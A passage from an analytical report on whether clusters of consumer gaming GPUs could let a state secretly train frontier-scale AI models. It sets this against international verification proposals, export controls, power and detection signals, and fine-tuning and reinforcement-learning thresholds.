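The 5090's figures benefit from 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 can also use. At 40% MFU, which is closer to the Llama 3.1 run's utilization, the H100 would need about 490 kWh.

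Judging by rated power, which is only a rough guide to actual consumption, 4090s could do a little under half as much training as A100s on the same electricity supply, and between a third and a half as much as H100s.

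## How far the results extend to covert frontier-scale training

A government that agreed to limit AI training would want to check that other governments were complying. Most proposals for doing this rely on tracking data-centre GPUs, because frontier-scale training takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. Gaming cards would be a gap in such a system if a state could secretly train a frontier-scale model on them. Some proposals set much lower limits, which a state could break with far fewer cards.

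### What the verification proposals count

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of compliance checks. Three observe AI chips through security features in the chip, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. In a footnote, they concede that the three chip-based layers would be undermined if extremely decentralized networks of thousands of consumer devices could do the prohibited training. They expect the other three could still work, because such a network would probably need many accomplices.

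This concession applies to widely scattered devices, as in the volunteer runs over the internet. A state that put its own gaming cards in one building would also escape checks designed for AI chips, and would need fewer accomplices. But the building would need a large power supply and cooling system, which inspectors can look for regardless of which chips are inside.

Baker and colleagues consider only computing that would occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, partly because a lower threshold would extend monitoring to consumer hardware. They count 100 high-end gaming GPUs as equal to 33 H100s, so inspectors monitoring clusters of tens of H100s would have to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling 100 gaming cards.

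That comparison uses peak 8-bit integer speed, which overstates what gaming cards can do in training. With the 32-bit sums that training software normally uses, 100 RTX 4090s have the same peak 16-bit speed as 17 H100s. At the speeds achieved in the runs compared in the previous section, 116 TFLOP/s per RTX 4090 and 558 TFLOP/s per H100, they match about 21 H100s.

Other proposals also concentrate on specialized chips:

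- Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that an agreement would define certain chips as "AI chips" and exclude the rest. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. That reason is weaker for gaming cards. Their production is just as concentrated, but shops sell them to the public.
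- Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, define violations by total training compute or by the capacity of a data centre, which would apply to any chip. Several of their methods, such as heat imaging, energy monitoring and customs records, don't depend on whether a GPU was sold for gaming.
- *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that better decentralized training could vastly increase the number of organizations whose hardware matters. It expects the greatest effect on mechanisms that limit the size of a cluster or certify what a cluster is computing.
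- *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a recent overview of enforcement mechanisms, excludes consumer GPUs from its scope and leaves the question of whether they could produce violations to further research.

The most detailed compute limits are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of an existing model would have a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP. The draft would also ban clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized and frontier training takes thousands of them. Gaming cards are not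 specialized, and each one is not very expensive, so of these three features only the number required would still help inspectors.

### Export rules for the RTX 4090 and 5090

US export controls, unlike most of the treaty proposals, already cover the fastest gaming cards. The Commerce Department's rule of October 2023 uses a measure called total processing performance, a chip's peak speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China and some other countries. The rule exempts chips below that score if their maker neither designs nor markets them for data centres.

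The RTX 4090 scores about 5,285, which is 330.3 TFLOP/s multiplied by 16 bits. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,704, based on the 1,676 TFLOP/s that Luo, Cui and colleagues list for 4-bit arithmetic. Both score higher than an A100, at 4,992. The RTX 3090 scores about 2,300 and is exempt. NVIDIA responded to the rule by selling slower versions of the two newer gaming cards in China, the RTX 4090 D and the RTX 5090 D.

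A treaty that copied this definition would therefore cover the two gaming cards with the best training results. But an export rule only controls shipments to certain countries. It does not register cards people already own or stop anyone from buying them in the United States. The US government has also relaxed its licensing policy for some data-centre chips since 2023, so the scores show how the rule classified the cards, not how hard they are to get in late 2026.

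The Puro-2B run gives some idea of how these controls work in practice. Luo, Cui and colleagues, at a university in Beijing, trained the model on 96 RTX 5090s. They say policy and cost constraints made NVIDIA's newest data-centre accelerators, such as the GB200, unavailable to them.

### Cards and power needed

Puro-2B's second phase is the best starting point for an estimate, because it used more gaming cards than any other run or test described above. Each card averaged 192 TFLOP/s. If a card kept up that speed for 180 days without stopping, it would deliver:

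192 × 10¹² × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing a run's total compute by this figure gives the number of cards. The power column is that number times the 5090's rated 575 W, and excludes the servers' other components, the network and the cooling.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Comparison | RTX 5090s for 180 days | Power for the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty's monitoring threshold | 4 | 2 kW |
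| 10²³ | Draft treaty's limit on further training | 34 | 20 kW |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty's ban on training runs | 335 | 193 kW |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model | 1,675 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁵ | Most powerful models in 2024 | 3,350 | 1.9 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 167,000 | 96 MW |

The figure for gpt-oss-120B comes from Scher and colleagues, and the one for 2024 comes from Wasil and colleagues. The last row uses Epoch AI's largest published estimate as of September 2025, which was for xAI's Grok 4. Puro-2B used about one thirty-thousandth of that compute. The largest runs have probably grown since then. If they grew fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for frontier training, the largest run in September 2026 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and need more than 800,000 cards.

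A large state could afford the hardware for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP or for one that matches Grok 4's compute. At Luo, Cui and colleagues' monthly cost for an eight-card server, the 42 servers for the first run would cost about $4.4 million over five years, and the 20,900 servers for the second would cost about $2.2 billion over the same period.

These figures all assume that speed per card is the same at any cluster size, but in the Puro-2B run it fell by 19% as the cluster grew from 24 to 96 cards. A cluster would have 3.5 times as many cards as Puro-2B's second phase for 10²⁴ FLOP, 35 times as many for 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 1,700 times as many for Grok 4's compute.

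### Too few tokens per card

Adding cards speeds up training only if each card has enough work to do between updates, and enlarging the batch eventually stops helping. Puro-2B's batch held 6.3 million tokens, or about 65,000 for each of the 96 cards. Even a batch of 60 million tokens, spread over 167,000 cards, would leave each card with about 360.

In a pipeline, this shortage turns into idle time. Suppose the batch has b tokens for every card in the cluster, and the cards pass text along the pipeline in pieces of t tokens. For a long pipeline, the formula for idle time then simplifies to:

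idle share ≈ t / (t + b)

The length of the pipeline cancels out of the formula. A shorter pipeline has less idle time for a given amount of text, but it leaves room for more pipelines, so each gets a smaller share of the batch. The table applies the formula to whole sequences of 4,096 tokens and to the smaller slices that MEPipe introduced. The batch sizes are assumptions. Llama 2 used batches of about 4.2 million tokens, and 60 million is towards the upper end for large runs.

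| Cards | Tokens in batch | Tokens per card | Idle, whole sequences | Idle, 1,024-token slices | Idle, 256-token slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | 4.2 million | 12,500 | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| 3,350 | 16.8 million | 5,000 | 45% | 17% | 5% |
| 167,000 | 60 million | 360 | 92% | 74% | 42% |

Existing software could keep wasted capacity low on 335 cards. On 3,350, it would need short slices, which slow the arithmetic somewhat. On 167,000, a pipeline alone would waste a large share of the cluster's capacity even with the shortest slices.

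A longer run would help because it could use fewer cards, and halving the number of cards leaves twice as many tokens for each. But if the run took several years, the model would be out of date by the time training finished, and inspectors would have more time to find the cluster.

### Larger models on small cards

At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. With 80 layers, as in Llama 2 70B, each layer would have about 1.1 billion parameters, and its entire training state would take 18 GB, which fits on one RTX 5090. A run of this size could therefore combine pipeline parallelism, data parallelism and sharded optimizer values, as in Puro-2B. For example, 320 cards could hold eight copies of the model, each split across 40 cards with two layers per card. Weights, gradients and optimizer values would take 12 to 13 GB per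 card, leaving about 19 GB for activations and buffers.

For 10²⁵ FLOP, the model would have about 290 billion parameters. If it had 126 layers, like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each layer's weights and gradients would take about 9 GB. That still fits on a gaming card, so the method would not have to change, but nobody has tested it on such cards with a model this large.

The method stops working before training reaches 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because a single layer no longer fits on one card. A run of that size would train a model with about 2 trillion parameters. With 126 layers, each layer would have 16 billion parameters, and its weights and gradients alone would need 65 GB, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. The software would have to split every layer over several cards or keep fetching parts of it from elsewhere. The cards' combined memory would be sufficient, since the training state would take 33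 TB, less than 1% of the total across 167,000 cards.

Splitting layers is called tensor parallelism, and Luo, Cui and colleagues avoided it because of the slow links. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight 5090s, exchanging data between the cards would have taken five times as long as the arithmetic. The exchanges would take much less time relative to the arithmetic in a very large model, because the data exchanged grows with the model's width, while the arithmetic grows with the square of the width. A 2-trillion-parameter model with 126 layers would be about 37,000 numbers wide, nine times as wide as the 7-billion-parameter one. If each layer were split across four cards attached to the same processor, the exchanges would take only about a fifth as long as the arithmetic, even at the rate that Luo, Cui and colleagues measured with NVIDIA's unmodified driver.

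Tensor parallelism would also reduce the idle time. Four cards working on the same layer have 1,440 tokens between them instead of 360, which lowers the idle share with 256-token slices from 42% to about 15%. Together, the two losses would cut speed per card to roughly 70% of the speed in Puro-2B's second phase. The run would then need about 240,000 cards drawing 138 MW.

This estimate is optimistic. It assumes evenly divided work, a network that doesn't slow down across 30,000 servers, and a dense model, in which every token uses all the parameters. Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which has narrower layers, has more training state for the same arithmetic, and must send tokens to the cards that hold the right experts. All three differences make slow links delay training more. A state could train a dense model instead, but would probably need more compute to reach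 the same ability.

On paper, slow links and small memory do not rule out frontier-scale training on gaming cards. But the estimate depends on using a form of parallelism that the published runs on 4090s and 5090s avoided, and on using it at more than a thousand times the scale of any of those runs.

### Failures and memory errors

More cards also mean more failures. MEPipe bases its reliability estimate on an A100 failure rate of one every 12 hours for about a thousand cards. At that rate, a cluster of 335 cards would have a failure every day and a half, one of 3,350 cards every three and a half hours, and one of 167,000 cards about every four minutes.

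The two smaller clusters could restart from a recent copy of the training state after each failure and lose little time. On the largest, the next failure would often arrive before the restart had finished, so the software would have to isolate the faulty server and let the rest continue, as the volunteer runs did when machines dropped out. Data-centre clusters with 100,000 or more GPUs have the same problem, but each data-centre card does more work than a gaming card, so a run needs fewer of them.

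The most useful missing measurement is probably the failure rate of gaming cards over months at full load. If they failed five times as often as the A100s, the cluster of 3,350 cards would be interrupted every 43 minutes, but it could still make progress if restarts took only a few minutes.

Undetected memory errors could be worse than failures that stop a card, because they can corrupt the weights. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found roughly one to thirty memory errors per billion device-hours. If a card counts as one device, 167,000 cards running for 180 days would have about one to twenty errors. Regular checks would easily manage that many, but the studies date from 2011 and 2015, covered other hardware, and don't include arithmetic faults.

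### What a large site would reveal

A cluster of gaming cards that matched Grok 4's training compute in 180 days would draw 96 MW for the cards alone, and more with servers, networks and cooling. The cards would use about 415 GWh over the run. About 58,000 H100s running at 558 TFLOP/s could do the same training in the same time on about 40 MW. A secret site would therefore need more than twice as much power with gaming cards as with H100s, and it would release almost all of that energy as heat.

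Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's compute from its energy use, though they warn that such estimates may be too coarse to catch small violations. For gaming cards, the estimate would err on the side of caution, because an inspector who assumed that a site full of 5090s contained H100s would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 2.4.

The purchases could also attract attention. A gaming cluster still needs equipment that home users never buy, such as the InfiniBand adapter in each of Puro-2B's servers. Baker and colleagues list information from data-centre suppliers as a useful supplement to their main layers, since data centres contain many specialized parts besides the AI chips. Orders for tens of thousands of network adapters could be more informative than orders for the GPUs. Wasil and colleagues propose, among other methods, checking customs records for a sudden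 rise in GPU imports.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, inspections and supplier records only as supplements, because a determined state could get around each one. The case for detecting a 96 MW site therefore depends on combining several kinds of evidence, including evidence from the people who built and ran it. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people. Published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini.

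None of this helps much with a small cluster. The cards needed for 10²⁴ FLOP would draw 193 kW, and many ordinary data centres use far more. The Puro-2B paper has 11 authors, and although a state would also need people to buy and maintain the hardware, the total could be small enough to weaken the personnel-based layers. Baker and colleagues add that AI systems may take over more of the engineering, which would further reduce the number of possible whistleblowers.

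### How the balance could shift

The best argument for taking gaming cards seriously is how quickly the obstacles to training on them have shrunk. Measured utilization rose from about a fifth of a gaming card's available speed with Merak in 2022 to 70% with MEPipe in 2025, on a model five times as large. Offloading, 8-bit arithmetic and better communication software have brought further gains.

Gaming GPUs could train faster than they did in the runs described above, none of which used 4-bit arithmetic for training. The RTX 5090's listed 4-bit peak is four times its 8-bit peak.

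The remaining limits are mostly physical. Software can reduce how much data the cards need to hold or send, but it cannot change their memory size, their PCIe bandwidth, the power needed for each operation or how often cards break.

Better algorithms matter even more than better use of the cards. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 10²⁴ in a little under six years, and the cluster would shrink from 167,000 cards to 335. Progress can also come in jumps, and by the same estimate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold by itself. Scher and colleagues conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and that monitoring them might be impossible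 and would be morally undesirable. This is partly why they propose limits on AI research as well as on training.

For now, the lack of evidence at scale weighs against the claim. None of the published runs described above used 100 or more gaming cards in one cluster, and problems with networks, faulty cards and software tend to appear only when someone builds a larger system.

Falling compute needs could eventually let a state with old gaming cards reach today's frontier, but they would also help developers with data-centre GPUs, who would have moved on by then. A model that is six years behind may be tolerable if the agreement is meant to stop anyone from gaining a lead, but if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability from existing, the delay only postpones it. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can prevent a given capability indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing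 the most advanced models so that others have time to prepare defences.

A state that can spend billions of dollars and supply 100 MW could instead make its own AI chips or keep some data-centre GPUs out of the count. Both would give more training per card and per watt than gaming cards. Gaming cards are a more plausible choice for a project too small to justify either option, or for a state without access to better chips.

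### Lower thresholds

The evidence is much stronger for the limits in the draft treaty. Puro-2B used 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, so it would have needed approval under the treaty's 10²² FLOP threshold. Pluralis-8B also exceeded the threshold, though gaming cards supplied only part of its compute. At the speed of Puro-2B's first phase, 24 RTX 5090s would pass the threshold in about 20 days.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need a few hundred cards. No one has published such a run, but the step from 96 cards to 335 is modest, the model's layers fit on the cards, and existing software can keep idle time low. A competent team could probably do it, perhaps with more cards or a few more months than the table gives. The run would use about a quarter of the compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and describe as near the frontier in 2025.

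The draft's limit on cluster size would help if it applied to gaming cards. The limit is 16 H100s, which match about 76 RTX 5090s in peak speed. Puro-2B's second phase would have exceeded it, but not the first. At 192 TFLOP/s per card, a cluster of 75 would take 804 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the size limit supports the ban on large runs reasonably well. However, the same cluster would pass the 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold in eight days and the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training in 80. With 80 GB each, 16 H100s have only as much memory as 40 RTX 5090s, so a limit that also counted memory would be about twice as strict.

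A cluster of a few hundred cards would be difficult to detect whatever chips it used. The 335 RTX 5090s are equivalent to about 115 H100s at the achieved speeds, far fewer than the "thousands" of AI chips that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors may have to watch even relatively small data centres, because several sites with around 5,000 chips could work together on one large run. Each of those sites would still have more than ten times as many chips as a gaming cluster for 10²⁴ FLOP. An agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore need ways to find small clusters of any type of chip, and adding gaming cards to the list of covered chips would solve only part of the problem.

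### Fine-tuning open-weight models

Compute limits barely restrict fine-tuning. Training a LoRA adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model on 73 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/500 of the lowest threshold in the draft treaty. Updating all of the model's weights on a billion tokens would still take only 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A developer would have to train that model on about 240 billion tokens to reach the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training.

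The published results leave little doubt that two to four gaming cards can fine-tune models of this size. To catch such work, a verification system would have to inspect home computers and university offices. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small-scale computing from their scope, though they acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use.

Controlling the weights is the more practical safeguard, as long as the developer has not released them. Scher and Thiergart propose security strong enough to keep the weights inside a monitored data centre. That would prevent fine-tuning on gaming cards or any other hardware outside the site.

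### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to judge. It needs more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, but much of that compute goes into generating attempts at problems, which doesn't require fast links between machines. Gaming cards are also at less of a disadvantage in generating text than in training. A GPU that produces one token at a time spends much of its time reading weights from memory, and a 4090 is closer to an H100 in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed.

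Suppose a project used 10²³ FLOP in total and, as in INTELLECT-2, used four fifths of it to generate attempts. If RTX 5090s generated attempts at a quarter of Puro-2B's training speed and trained at the full speed, the project would need roughly 115 cards for 180 days. The quarter is a guess, since none of the experiments described above measured it. The estimate also assumes that each server can hold a complete copy of the model. Eight RTX 5090s have 256 GB of memory, more than enough for a 70-billion-parameter model in 16 bits, but a trillion-parameter model would need about 500 GB even in 4 bits.

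Such a project would be harder to recognize than pretraining on the same number of cards, because the cards that generate attempts could be in many places and the project would look like ordinary use of a model. Baker and colleagues note that distinguishing training from ordinary use is already too crude a test for many rules, since model-generated data may become a growing part of training.

An agreement that counted only pretraining would miss training done afterward. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for this later training, and they warn that new methods that make much better use of it would threaten both their agreement and its verification. A state that started from a strong open-weight model could skip pretraining, the stage that needs the most closely connected hardware. No published experiment shows how much reinforcement learning on gaming cards could then improve such a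 model.
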